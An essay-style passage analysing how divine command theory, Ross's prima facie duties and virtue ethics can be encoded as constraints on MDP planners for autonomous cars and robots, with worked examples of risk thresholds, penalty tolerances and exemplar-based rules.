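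Jackson and Smith also consider a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, a case Tarsney discusses in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Killing both with one bullet is a single act with a risk of 0.0784, so it seems that he may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

A planner with a risk threshold for each action also has this problem. Suppose driving a road carries a 0.0784 chance of harm. If the developer models the road as one step, the threshold forbids the car from using it. If the map divides the road into two stretches with a risk of 0.04 each, the car is allowed to drive all of it, although the total risk is the same.

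Tarsney accepts thresholds and replies that a theory of this kind should judge single choices, not combinations of them. Hitting two skiers with one bullet still involves two choices, because the marksman could have shot either alone. But if his only options are to kill both with one bullet or neither, there is one choice and it exceeds the threshold. Whether he may shoot both then depends on whether he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. For a planner, this reply would also require a principled way to count choices, but the steps of an MDP are usually chosen for convenience.

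### A limit on the whole policy

Another reply is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything the agent does. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). On this view, once the marksman has shot the first skier, shooting the second is no longer permissible, because it would take the total risk above the threshold.

Planners suit this reply because they already evaluate whole policies. At the junction, the probability of ever entering H is 0.2*x*. A limit of 0.05 on this probability allows *x* to be as high as 0.25, and the best permitted value is −7.25. A limit of 0.05 on each action would rule out the short road, since its risk is 0.2, and leave the value at −8.

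The limit on the whole policy is therefore the more permissive one here, and an absolutist should dislike what it permits. One time in four, the car takes a road with a 0.2 chance of leading into the crowd, and the policy still satisfies the limit because the car chooses the road at random.

Whether a plan meets the limit also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose every trip carries a risk of 0.0001. A plan for one trip passes. A plan for 512 trips just passes, with a total risk of 0.0499, and a plan for 513 fails. At two trips a day, the car would have to stop after about eight and a half months. Over an unlimited future, any constant risk per trip adds up to certainty, so no policy that keeps driving passes, whatever limit below 1 the developer chooses. But if the car makes a new plan every morning with a new allowance of 0.05, it can drive for ever. The marksman who plans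 one shot at a time can likewise shoot both skiers.

Huemer makes a similar objection with criminal trials. Suppose punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden above a risk of 0.05, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, 0.00005. If every conviction carries that chance, the total risk exceeds 0.05 at the 1,026th conviction, so a large country could hardly have a criminal justice system. The rule also leaves unclear whose acts should count. The standard of proof rises towards certainty if each jury has to consider all earlier juries, but depends on who is on the jury if jurors count only their own past verdicts. Similarly, a car manufacturer would have to decide whether the limit applies to one car or to the whole fleet.

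Discounting also gives later entries into H less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 0.2 chance of entering H after twenty steps counts as only 0.024. A cap of 0.05 on discounted entries would allow that risk but rule out the same chance at the first step. The developer can correct the weighting by putting a clock in the state and dividing each occupancy measure by the discount for its time step, which keeps the constraint linear.

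Applying the limit to the whole policy answers Jackson and Smith's objection within a single plan, because the planner never approves two acts separately and then rejects them together. The same inconsistency still arises between plans, and the prohibition doesn't determine how long a period counts as one plan, so someone has to choose it.

### Limiting the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by asking what the constraint is for. If it rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, what matters is the risk to each individual. Each skier's chance of being wrongly killed is 0.04, which does not exceed the threshold, so neither is entitled to object and the marksman may shoot both, whether he uses one bullet or two.

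Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a just war by any of several tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. With a limit of 10% risk per person, he may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Yet he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. A planner that limited only the risk per person could likewise spread the danger from its car over many streets, with no limit on the expected number of people hurt.

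Divine command theorists have a more basic reason not to simply adopt this reply. The reply depends on grounding the constraint in the possible victim's claims, but in divine command theory the prohibition binds because God issued it. They could say that God forbids imposing more than a certain risk on any one person, but they would need grounds for thinking that God commands this.

The threshold's level can look arbitrary, whichever quantity it applies to. Tarsney argues for one half. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a match. On an absolutist theory, keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary benefit and breaking one ranks below any ordinary loss. If the probability that they promised is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of merit, and more likely to reach some levels, so there is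 no good reason to prefer the match. Below one half, this fails because the match offers the better chance of an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken.

A threshold of one half would let the car take the short road every day. Tarsney agrees that it is too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum standard that other principles could make stricter. Tarsney also notes a religious precedent in probabiliorism, a view Catholic moral theologians discussed, on which a morally risky act is permissible only if it is more likely than not to be innocent. A religious ethics can therefore allow a small chance of wrongdoing, although the encoding forbids it.

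In Huemer's version of the threshold, a risk below it still needs a sufficiently good justification, such as saving ten people from an avalanche. A planner with a cap on risk, however, will take all the risk the cap allows to save a minute of driving, because within the cap it maximizes only the task reward.

Zero tolerance is most defensible when the list includes only what the machine itself controls. A car can guarantee that it won't choose to keep its speed when it meets a crowd, even though it can't guarantee that it will never meet one. "Close pass" is a forbidden state of this kind, and some policy avoids it with certainty. The driving demonstration by Svegliato and colleagues works the same way. Its forbidden states combine a road with a speed, and the car observes the pedestrian traffic before it chooses the speed.

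This brings the encoding closer to commands about acts. Some absolutists similarly forbid only intentional harm, assuming that people can be sure of their own intentions. Huemer replies that someone may still intend to harm a person without being sure whether that person is innocent. A car has a corresponding problem if its sensors may have missed the crowd.

### Where the list comes from

Divine command theorists hold that a command is binding because of its source. Wainwright and Jeffrey count it among the theory's attractions that obligations then hold regardless of what people desire. In the planner, an item in F has force because a developer put it there. The rules in the driving demonstration are sensible for a car, but they come from traffic engineering rather than revelation. They forbid driving 10 miles per hour above the speed limit and, in the stricter version, driving at the limit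 among many pedestrians.

A believer's reasons also help them work out what God has commanded. In Robert Adams's version of the theory, an understanding of God's goodness comes first, so a believer who seems to hear a command to sacrifice a child has grounds to doubt that it came from God. The planner has no comparable basis for rejecting an entry in its list. If the developer forbids the hospital entrance by mistyping a state number, the car will avoid the entrance as strictly as it avoids the crowd.

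Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor's "The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics" (2012) preserves more of this structure by expressing the theory in a formal logic, where commands can serve as premises for conclusions about what a robot ought to do. A proof can then show which command an obligation comes from, whereas a solver returns only a policy. A person still has to supply the premises. Svegliato and colleagues avoid logics because they find them harder to use as autonomous systems become more complex, and an MDP has the advantage of handling probabilities directly.

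The list is also fixed while the planner solves its problem. Rautenbach and Keet likewise don't let anyone change a set of principles while a machine is using it, because they worry that this would produce inconsistent reasoning. Different Christian groups can add principles to the standard set when they create their own version, but they cannot remove any. However, believers have to learn some commands, such as ritual ones, by being told. A machine with a fixed list cannot take a new command into account until somebody edits the list and reruns the planner.

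### Is the theory absolutist?

Svegliato and colleagues call divine command theory absolutist, which is right in the sense that no other consideration outranks God's command. But the theory needn't be absolutist in Tarsney's sense, on which acts of certain kinds are always forbidden or always obligatory, because God could forbid lying except to save a life. In discussing divine command theories, Wainwright and Jeffrey repeatedly describe truth-telling and promise-keeping as prima facie obligatory.

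The encoding is absolutist in Tarsney's sense because it forbids every state in F without exception. A developer can still allow an exception by splitting a state. For example, "Close pass with a dying passenger" could be a separate state from "Close pass" and be left out of F. Each exception makes the model larger, and the developer has to think of it in advance.

Rautenbach and Keet reject exceptions on principle. If lying is acceptable to save a life, they argue, someone will ask why it isn't acceptable to prevent serious injury, then public humiliation, then minor harm, until nothing remains of the rule. This argument supports caution about exceptions that people invent, but it has less force against an exception that is part of the command, since on this theory people have no authority to extend it.

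In Rautenbach and Keet's own example, commandments without exceptions conflict when an axe murderer asks a believer where his mother is. The believer must either lie or help to get her killed. Rautenbach and Keet leave such conflicts to a possible extension that would rank or weight the commandments. Under a ranking, the ban on killing would always prevail over the ban on lying, whereas under weights enough lies could in principle outweigh a death, so the commandments would no longer be absolute.

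## Prima facie duties as a cap on expected penalties

Ross thought that perhaps we are always subject to more than one prima facie duty. A machine that follows his theory must therefore sometimes neglect a duty. Svegliato and colleagues allow this by putting a penalty on each neglected duty and capping the expected total penalty.

The ethical context has three parts: a set of duties; a penalty function φ(δ, s), which gives the penalty for neglecting duty δ in state s; and a tolerance τ. The developer also specifies which duties the machine neglects in each state. Let P(s) be the sum of the penalties for those duties. The expected cumulative penalty of a policy π from state s, N^π(s), then satisfies

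N^π(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) [P(s′) + N^π(s′)]

A policy passes if this quantity, averaged over the start distribution, is at most τ. In occupancy measures, the moral constraint is

Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) P(s′) ≤ τ

It is linear, and it remains a single inequality however many duties the developer lists.

Suppose the car at the junction has one duty, to take care around pedestrians. It neglects this duty in the crowded street, H, with a penalty of 10, and the tolerance is 1. If the car takes the short road with probability *x*, and that road leads to H with probability 0.2, the constraint is 0.2 × 10 × *x* ≤ 1, so *x* can be at most 0.5. At *x* = 0.5, the car's value is −8 + 3 × 0.5 = −6.5, and the price of morality is 1.5. A tolerance of 0 would bring back the total ban on H, while a tolerance of 2 would let the car take the short road every time.

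One trip in ten goes through the crowd, with a penalty of 10, and the other nine have no penalty, so the expected penalty is 1 even though no single trip has a penalty of 1. Because the cap applies to the expected penalty, it treats a guaranteed penalty of 1 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty of 1,000.

### Why the best policy tosses a coin

The car has two policies that don't involve chance. Always taking the long road has a value of −8 and an expected penalty of 0, and always taking the short road has a value of −5 and an expected penalty of 2. Choosing between them at random can give any combination of value and expected penalty on the straight line between these two points. The cap falls halfway along this line, and the planner chooses that point because each extra trip on the short road saves time.

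An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. With one linear cap, there is still an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one of the states it visits, provided some policy satisfies the cap. This is because the simplex algorithm returns a solution with no more positive quantities than the program has independent conditions. There is one condition for each state the policy visits, plus one for the cap, so the policy can use two actions in at most one state. In the driving demonstration, for example, the car at the loosest tolerance chooses at random between normal and high speed only on its first road in light pedestrian traffic.

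Ross would have trouble accepting a coin toss at the junction. He thought we should study a situation until we form the considered opinion that one duty is more incumbent than the others, and that we are then bound to do it. The roads, the risk and the duty are the same every morning, so it is hard to see how the coin could make the short road right on some mornings and wrong on others.

Tossing a coin is easier to defend when duties tie. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, reads Ross as holding that an act is right if no alternative has a better balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. If two acts tie for the best balance, both are right, and the agent may as well toss a coin. The junction has no such tie, because the long road neglects no duty. A lottery might also be a fair way to share an unavoidable danger between two streets, and Ross counted justice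 among the duties. But the planner's odds come from the tolerance, and they don't give anyone in H a fairer share of anything.

A developer who rules out randomizing, as in the earlier example of a nonlinear principle, can no longer just solve a single linear program.

### Late neglect counts for less

The recursion for the expected cumulative penalty has no discount factor, but occupancy measures are discounted, so the two formulas describe different tests. They agree at the junction only because the car can enter H on its first transition, which has a weight of 1. The tenth transition has a weight of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The same undiscounted recursion appears in Svegliato and colleagues' 2020 paper.

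The difference can change whether a policy is permitted. Suppose a policy is certain to neglect the duty of care once, on the tenth transition, with a penalty of 10. The recursion gives an expected penalty of 10, while the constraint gives 3.87. With a tolerance of 4, the policy violates the moral principle but satisfies the constraint meant to express it. The constraint would reject the same neglect on the first transition, so a car could satisfy it by circling the block until the discounted penalty fell below the tolerance.

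The gap is wider for tasks that never end. If a hospital robot disturbs patients at every step and each disturbance carries a penalty of 0.1, the undiscounted total grows without limit, so no finite tolerance permits the behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so a tolerance of 1 lets the robot disturb patients forever.

Multiplying N^π(s′) by γ in the recursion makes the two formulas agree, which is probably what Svegliato and colleagues intended. But the penalties are then discounted, and nothing in Ross suggests that an injury next week matters less than one today. To leave them undiscounted, the developer needs a task that ends and must include a clock in the state, as with the limit on total risk for forbidden states.

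### Neglecting a duty to save time

The encoding departs furthest from Ross in what it accepts as a reason to neglect a duty. For Ross, a duty gives way only to another duty that is more pressing in the circumstances. He thought we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one person to give alms to another, even though we also have a real duty to help the second person. At the junction, the car has no competing duty and saves only three minutes by risking neglect. The long road satisfies every duty, so Ross's theory gives the car no reason to neglect one, but under the cap it takes that risk every other day.

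One reply is that speed can be a duty too, for example if the car's owner has promised to get a passenger to an interview. The promise then belongs in the set of duties, with a penalty for breaking it that makes its weight explicit. The driving demonstration includes a similar duty of smooth operation, which the car neglects if it drives slowly in light traffic. It also includes a duty of careful operation, which the car neglects if it drives fast, or at normal speed among many pedestrians. But these two duties never conflict, because the car can always satisfy both by driving at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic. Whatever tolerance the developer sets, the car uses it to save time.

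The cap can also go wrong when duties do conflict. Suppose a delivery company has promised the residents of Canal Road that its cars won't use their street. The only alternative is Market Road, where a car has to pass close to a crowd. Canal Road has a penalty of 2 and takes nine minutes, and Market Road has a penalty of 8 and takes five. The tolerance is 8.

Ross would break the promise, since it is comparatively trivial and people could get hurt on Market Road. But both roads are within the tolerance, so the planner compares only their times. It sends the car past the crowd, neglecting the graver duty, because that route is four minutes faster.

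Lowering the tolerance works only at one exact value. If the car takes Market Road with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2 + 6*q*. With a tolerance of 5, the car still takes Market Road half the time. With a tolerance of 2, it always takes Canal Road, and with anything less, no policy passes. But at the junction, a tolerance of 2 lets the car take the short road every day. The tolerance has to equal the smallest penalty possible in each situation, which is 0 at the junction and 2 in the delivery case.

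### Minimizing the penalty first

A planner can compute this smallest penalty itself and then plan under it by solving two linear programs. The first ignores the task and finds the lowest expected penalty that any policy can achieve. The second maximizes the task reward among the policies that achieve it. The car takes the long road at the junction and Canal Road in the delivery case, and time matters only when policies tie for the lowest expected penalty. Some policy always meets this cap, so a conflict of duties never makes the system unrealizable.

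This repair handles both examples correctly, but it makes the car extremely cautious. Suppose the car can wait at the junction forever, and the long road has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to H. Driving has an expected penalty of at least 0.00001 and waiting has none, so the car never leaves. Under a cap of 1, it could drive. For Ross, waiting usually violates some duty too, since it may break a promise or leave somebody without help. The developer therefore has to list these duties as well. If breaking the promise to a passenger has a penalty of 1, the car sets off. An incomplete list matters more under this repair than under a cap, because any duty on the list takes precedence over everything missing from it.

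The repair resembles a theory that the philosopher Ned Markosian calls Rossian Minimalism, on which an act is right if and only if it minimizes total prima facie wrongness. Olsen argues that Ross's own theory is better, or at least a version of it that evaluates whole possible worlds. The two theories differ when an act does some good but nobody would be wronged if it were not done. Suppose a car on its way home can make a detour to give a stranded hiker a lift. If its penalties cover only injuries and broken promises, both routes have a penalty of 0 and the car drives straight home. On Ross's theory, the lift counts in favour of the detour. The developer can reproduce this with a penalty for leaving the hiker behind, but then has to think of leaving the hiker as neglecting a duty.

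It is also debatable whether duty should always come before the task. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tests this with a simulated delivery robot. A person has fallen into a river and can't get out alone, but won't drown. The robot can go straight to the person, or take a slightly longer route and deliver its package on the way. It goes straight to the person because its design puts moral obligations before the delivery. Dargasz thinks the longer route is probably permissible, though not morally best.

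A planner could allow such a detour by accepting policies whose expected penalty is within a small margin of the minimum. The margin permits some trading again. With a margin of 1 in the delivery case, the expected penalty, 2 + 6*q*, can be as high as 3, so the car takes Market Road one time in six. But unlike a fixed tolerance, the margin applies only to avoidable neglect, so a developer doesn't have to guess how much neglect is unavoidable.

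### One scale for every duty

Ross denied that prima facie duties have a fixed order of importance. He wrote that how strongly each one binds us depends on the circumstances. He thought that the duty not to injure others is more stringent than the duty to help them, and that keeping a promise normally comes before benevolence, but helping someone whose need is serious enough can take priority over a promise.

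The penalty for violating a duty can vary with the situation because the penalty function depends on the state as well as the duty. Breaking a promise can have a penalty of 1 if it delays a chat and 50 if it strands someone at night. Supplying these numbers is difficult. Five duties and a thousand states could require 5,000 penalties, and a developer will be tempted to give each duty the same penalty in every state, which restores the fixed ranking that Ross rejected. Even a developer who supplies every number has to do so before the situation arises, whereas Ross expected people to study the situation they are in.

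On Olsen's interpretation, the use of numbers is less foreign to Ross than it may seem. Particularists think that moral principles play little or no part in determining what is right, and Olsen argues that Ross is no more a particularist about actual duty than a utilitarian or a Kantian is. On this reading, Ross has a general principle that compares totals of rightness and wrongness, but no formula for the amounts that make up those totals.

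The encoding assumes that penalties can be added across duties and across time. If disturbing a library reader has a penalty of 1 and knocking someone over has a penalty of 500, then 501 disturbances are worse than one collision. Some people will accept this, but others will say that no number of disturbances is as bad as a collision. Adding penalties is also questionable when duties overlap. Suppose a car's owner has promised both a woman and her husband that the car will collect her at six. If the car is late, the owner breaks both promises and the encoding doubles the penalty, but it is doubtful that two promises of the same lift bind twice as strongly as one.

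A developer could keep duties separate by giving each its own cap. In the delivery case, the car would take Canal Road if the tolerance were 2 for broken promises and 0 for endangering people. These constraints are still linear. But separate caps have the same weakness as a single tolerance. They are fixed in advance, and if every road passed a crowd, no policy would satisfy them.

### What an outweighed duty leaves behind

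Ross thought that justly breaking a promise still brings compunction and a duty to make amends. The eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, by contrast, wrote that a competing consideration can suspend or cancel an obligation. For Ross, the outweighed duty stays in force, and what remains of it is often called a moral residue.

For Ross, an agent who justifiably neglects one duty for the sake of a graver one still owes an apology. The planner has nothing that corresponds to this. Once the car has driven through the crowd and reached G, it is in the same state as if it had taken the long road, because the penalty affects only which policy the planner chooses. The total penalty also doesn't distinguish between neglecting a duty for the sake of a graver one and neglecting it to save time, although Ross would consider only the first justified.

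A constraint on policies can't capture regret, but a planner can include reparation because it is an act. Like fidelity and gratitude, reparation is a duty that depends on the past, so the state would have to record the broken promise. A new duty would then penalize the machine for ending the day without making amends.

A smaller improvement, which needs no change to the model, is to use the occupancy measures to calculate the expected penalty for each duty before adding the penalties up. In the delivery case, the program could then report that the chosen policy breaks the promise to Canal Road, so the company knows whom to apologize to.

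### Learning how duties weigh against each other

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson had already taken a different approach to Ross's duties. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, describes how the Andersons' system, GenEth, learned principles from the judgements of experts. Experts in a field such as health care name the ethically relevant features of their work and then decide which action is right in a set of dilemmas.

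GenEth represents each action by a list of whole numbers, usually from −2 to 2, that show how far it satisfies or violates each duty. For example, one action might score 1 for preventing harm to a patient and −1 for respecting the patient's autonomy, while the alternative scores −1 and 2. The system then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples. A machine can use the resulting principle to decide which of two actions to prefer in new cases.

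This design keeps the features separate until the principle compares them, and people can read and dispute its conclusions. It also explains where the weights come from, since experts only have to judge cases. However, the scores are coarse, and the logic works only if the experts' judgements are consistent.

Alcaraz and colleagues' own system (2024) represents more of the structure of a moral situation. It gives each reason for or against an action a numerical weight, and includes facts that change a reason's weight without being reasons themselves. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it.

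In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise has a weight of 2 and your own pleasure 2, so eating the cake scores 4. Your niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her pleasure 2, but she stole a toy, which counts 3 against rewarding her. Giving her the cake scores 2, so you should eat it. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts it, so it no longer counts. You also learn that your niece is sorry, which reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it to her scores 4.

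You have something to make up for if you break a promise because a greater need outweighs it, but not if someone has released you from the promise. The extra structure helps because a single penalty total can't represent this difference. With only a total, all that matters in both cases is whether the policy stays under the cap.

Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best ones. For each test, they generated a random structure of reasons with known weights, produced 500 artificial cases from it, and gave the algorithm 200 of them with the right answers but without the weights. With 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right answer in roughly 90 to 95% of the other 300 cases. Accuracy stayed above 90% on average even when each training case had a 40% chance of getting a random answer.

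Giving every consideration the same weight already produced 62 to 73% accuracy, and learning the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the structure, which the algorithm doesn't learn and people would have to supply. The right answers came from the same kind of model, so the tests show that the algorithm can recover weights where such weights exist. They don't show whether real moral judgements have this form, and Alcaraz and colleagues cite Geoff Keeling's critique of adding up reasons at all.

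Their system chooses between options in a single situation and has no model of what happens next. A developer could still use it with a planner by listing the considerations that hold in each state and calculating the penalties from them, instead of entering thousands of numbers by hand.

### A robot that acts on ranked reasons

Dargasz ranks reasons instead of using numerical weights. In her simulations, a robot has to carry a package across a bridge that people also use, and some of them fall into the water. The robot reasons with default rules, a formalism from the philosopher John Horty in which a rule holds unless a conflicting rule of higher priority defeats it. One rule forbids the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone in the water.

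The robot starts with no rules. When it does something wrong, a program called the moral judge identifies the obligation it failed to meet and the reason for that obligation. The robot adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was acting on. Separate components then carry out the obligations. A filter blocks actions that are likely to push someone, and a neural network trained for rescues takes control when someone needs help.

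The judge taught the robot to put rescuing first. In 1,000 test runs, the robot always delivered its package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of those. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, exactly as often as it detected a conflict between the two obligations.

Dargasz compared the reason-based robot with one that learned from a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. The weighted robot made a rescue in all 874 runs where someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait briefly for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the person would fall and waited there, so it made more rescues than the reason-based robot, which often finished its delivery before anyone fell. This advantage came from fitting one particular world closely. When Dargasz moved the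 dangerous spot, the weighted robot rescued someone in only 61 of the 791 runs where a person fell in. The reason-based robot also did badly until she retrained its rescue network, but she didn't have to retrain its other parts.

A more serious weakness of the reason-based robot is that its rules ignore probability. Dargasz started it 1,000 times in a situation where the two obligations conflicted, with a 0.5 chance that a collision would push someone off the bridge and a 0.1 chance at each step that the person in the water would drown. It pushed someone off 456 times and completed 761 rescues. With a 0.3 chance of drowning at each step, it pushed someone off 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. It rushed ahead in both cases because the ranking was the same.

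Minimizing expected penalties works better here. Suppose the bridge clears if the robot waits one step. Waiting adds at most 0.1 to the chance of a drowning, while rushing has a 0.5 chance of pushing someone off. The planner would therefore rush only if the penalty for a failed rescue were more than five times the penalty for a push. If waiting added 0.3 to the chance of a drowning, that threshold would fall to five thirds.

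Dargasz defends the judge's ranking by arguing that the judge doesn't know these probabilities. The ranking is still odd for a follower of Ross, who thought the duty not to injure people was more binding than the duty to help them. Ross might have let the robot push past someone if the risk to them was slight and the person in the water was about to drown, but a fixed ranking gives the same answer regardless of the risk or the urgency.

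## Virtue ethics as agreement with recorded exemplars

Weights, scores and rankings depend on somebody's judgement of what matters. Virtue ethicists would rather start from the actions of people who already judge well. Svegliato and colleagues base their third constraint on this idea and connect it with learning by demonstration, in which a robot learns a task from a skilled human operator.

The ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories. Each trajectory records what a moral exemplar, a person whose conduct the developer takes as the standard of virtue, did on one occasion. It lists a state, the exemplar's action there, the next state, and so on. The alignment function α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory in M contains action *a* in state *s*. A policy π passes if

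α(s, π(s)) is true, for every state s

In occupancy measures, Svegliato and colleagues print the constraint as

μ(s, a) ≤ [α(s, a)], for every state s and action a

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. So if no exemplar took an action in a given state, that action's occupancy measure there must be 0, and the machine never takes it in that state.

If the only exemplar takes the long road at the junction and then stays at the goal, G, the constraint rules out the short road. The car should then take the long road every day, as it does under a total ban on the crowded street.

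### The cap on permitted actions

The printed formula doesn't produce this result, because it also limits the actions that the exemplar took to an occupancy measure of 1. The limit makes no difference at the junction, which the car passes through only once. But the car stays at G forever, and when it takes the long road, the occupancy measure for staying there is 9. The linear program therefore has no solution, and the car cannot copy its exemplar.

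A cap of 1 would make sense for a probability, but occupancy measures add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at the junction. No single one can be larger than that. Using this total as the cap repairs the formula:

μ(s, a) ≤ [α(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The measure of 9 now fits under the cap, and the planner returns the long road. The new cap never restricts an action that an exemplar took, and it still forces the occupancy measures of all other actions to zero. Virtue ethics could also replace the cap with the form of constraint that Nashed and colleagues use in their later paper. They multiply an action's occupancy measure by 1 if the action violates the moral principle and by 0 if it doesn't, and require the product to be zero.

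The printed cap would reject a short trip and could accept a long one. If a car follows a fixed route, reaches its goal after *k* steps and stays there, the occupancy measure for staying is 10 × 0.9^*k* with a discount factor of 0.9. This falls below 1 only when *k* is at least 22. The mistake is in the formula and doesn't affect the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues report solutions for driving tasks in which the car also stays at its goal, so unless they used an unusually low discount factor, their software presumably enforces the rule differently.

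The developer also has to keep recording after the exemplar reaches G. By definition, a trajectory ends with a state, so if the recording stops as soon as the exemplar reaches G, it contains no action at G, and the car is permitted no action there.

### Situations nobody recorded

With the cap repaired, the constraint has the same form as the list of forbidden state-action pairs that a developer might write for divine command theory. Unlike that list, however, a record of exemplars forbids every pair it leaves out. Both constraints give the planner an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so it does not need to randomize its choices as it does under a cap on expected penalties.

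Forbidding every action outside the record is very strict, because the moral principle applies to every state, and so a policy can pass only if exemplars have acted in all of them. The exemplar at the junction never drove through the crowded street, H, so no action in H is permitted. The system is therefore unrealizable by definition, although the linear program still returns the long road, as it did when the depot had no permitted exit.

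Chance causes a further problem. Suppose a second exemplar takes the short road on a quiet day. The record now includes the short road, but one trip in five on that road leads to H, where no exemplar has acted. The occupancy measure of H must be zero, so the car still has to take the long road. She was willing to take the short road, and the car is barred from it only because she happened not to meet the crowd. If a hazard appears on one trip in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 recorded trips for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

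The developer could instead let the car do anything in states that nobody recorded. The car would then take the short road every day, whereas the other default keeps it off that road with the same two recordings. Neither result depends on how the second exemplar would have behaved in a crowd.

On Hursthouse's account, the right action is what a virtuous person *would* characteristically do, even in a situation that no virtuous person has yet met. Svegliato and colleagues describe virtue ethics as concerned with what such a person does in a "similar situation", but their alignment function requires exactly the same state. If each street is a separate state, an exemplar who slows down for crowds on School Street gives the car no guidance for Mill Lane.

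The driving demonstration avoids the problem by describing the cautious exemplars with a general rule that, on any road, they drive at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and slowly in heavy traffic. The rule is sensible, but a developer who can write it down does not need exemplars.

### Combining the conduct of different people

The alignment function checks one state and one action at a time, so a planner can combine steps from different recordings. For example, two experienced nurses might steer a hospital robot by remote control while it records what they do. The first sends it from the nurses' station into the hall and across to a patient who has called for help. The second, after finishing her round, sends it across the hall to its charger.

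If the states record only the robot's location, it may now do either thing whenever it is in the hall. If the task rewards count only travel time and the charger is nearer, the robot leaves the nurses' station and goes straight to the charger while the patient waits. Each of its steps matches something a nurse did, but neither nurse would have left the patient waiting. The developer can separate the two cases by recording in the state whether the robot has finished its work.

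If two exemplars drive through the same ten junctions and choose different roads at each, the planner can splice their choices into 1,024 routes, only two of which anybody drove. Many of these routes will be harmless, and some will be useful, because a car that could only replay complete recordings could not reach a new address along familiar streets. Splicing does damage when an action was right because of something that happened earlier, or because of a fact that the state leaves out.

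A fact missing from the state can also make one unusual trip the standard for every later one. Suppose 100 considerate people drive along School Street. When they meet the crowd, 99 slow down, but one keeps her speed because she has a badly injured passenger. The state doesn't include passengers, so her recorded trip makes it permissible for any car to keep its speed. The planner always does so because it saves four minutes. From home, the car's value is −3.6, the same as with no moral test.

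By the definition, adding exemplars can only widen the planner's choice, although the price of morality rose in the driving experiments when Svegliato and colleagues added more. A developer could require more agreement, such as by permitting an action only if at least a tenth of the exemplars who were in that state took it. This would exclude the hurried driver. It would also exclude a rare response that was right for a reason the state records only coarsely, such as braking hard for a child when the state records only "crowded". Where good people would reasonably act differently, requiring only one match has the advantage of allowing either action.

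### Character and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone from a single act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. Svegliato and colleagues could reply that their planner doesn't attribute virtues to anyone. The developer decides beforehand who is virtuous, using whatever evidence is available, and the planner needs only a record of what those people did.

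This reply still leaves the developer with work to do, because good people sometimes act out of character, and a recording includes those acts even though Hursthouse's criterion excludes them. Full virtue is rare, and according to the encyclopedia, people who are kind in most situations may be less than kind to strangers with the wrong accent. If a developer recorded such a person at a reception desk, the robot could be curt with those strangers too.

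Whether the missing reasons matter depends on the version of virtue ethics. Michael Slote judges an action by the agent's motives. A planner has only its task rewards, so it is hard to see how he could count its careful driving as good. Linda Zagzebski judges an action by whether a virtuously motivated person would perform an action of that sort. On her account, even a shopkeeper who is honest only because he fears being caught does the right thing. A car that copies a considerate driver can likewise do the right thing without being considerate itself.

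Even at its best, an ECAS resembles what Aristotle called continence more than virtue. The continent person does what is right but has to control a desire to do otherwise, while the fully virtuous person has no such desire. At the junction, the rewards always favour the short road, and only the constraint keeps the car off it. The comparison is loose, since a car feels no temptation, but because the task and the ethics are separate, the crowd never affects a route's reward.

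A fixed policy is more stable than any human character, because it gives the same action, or the same probabilities for each action, every time the machine is in a given state. But a virtue also shows across many kinds of situation. An honest person tells the truth, prefers honest colleagues and raises her children to be honest. Recordings of how someone drives, for example, don't show how a car should speak to its passengers.

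### When a virtuous person is the wrong model

In "Virtue and Right" (2003), Robert Johnson argued that people who fall short of virtue ought to do some things that a fully virtuous person would not. A habitual liar who wants to reform might keep a list of his lies and reflect on it, but a completely honest person has no lies to list. In "Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics" (2010), McAleer adds that a temperate shopper can walk safely past the ice cream, while McAleer himself had better avoid the aisle. If right acts are the ones a virtuous person would do, then neither keeping the list nor avoiding the aisle is right.

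In *Virtues for the Imperfect*, Nieswandt and Hlobil explain how to generate more counterexamples. Any situation works if no fully virtuous person could be in it but there is still a right thing to do.

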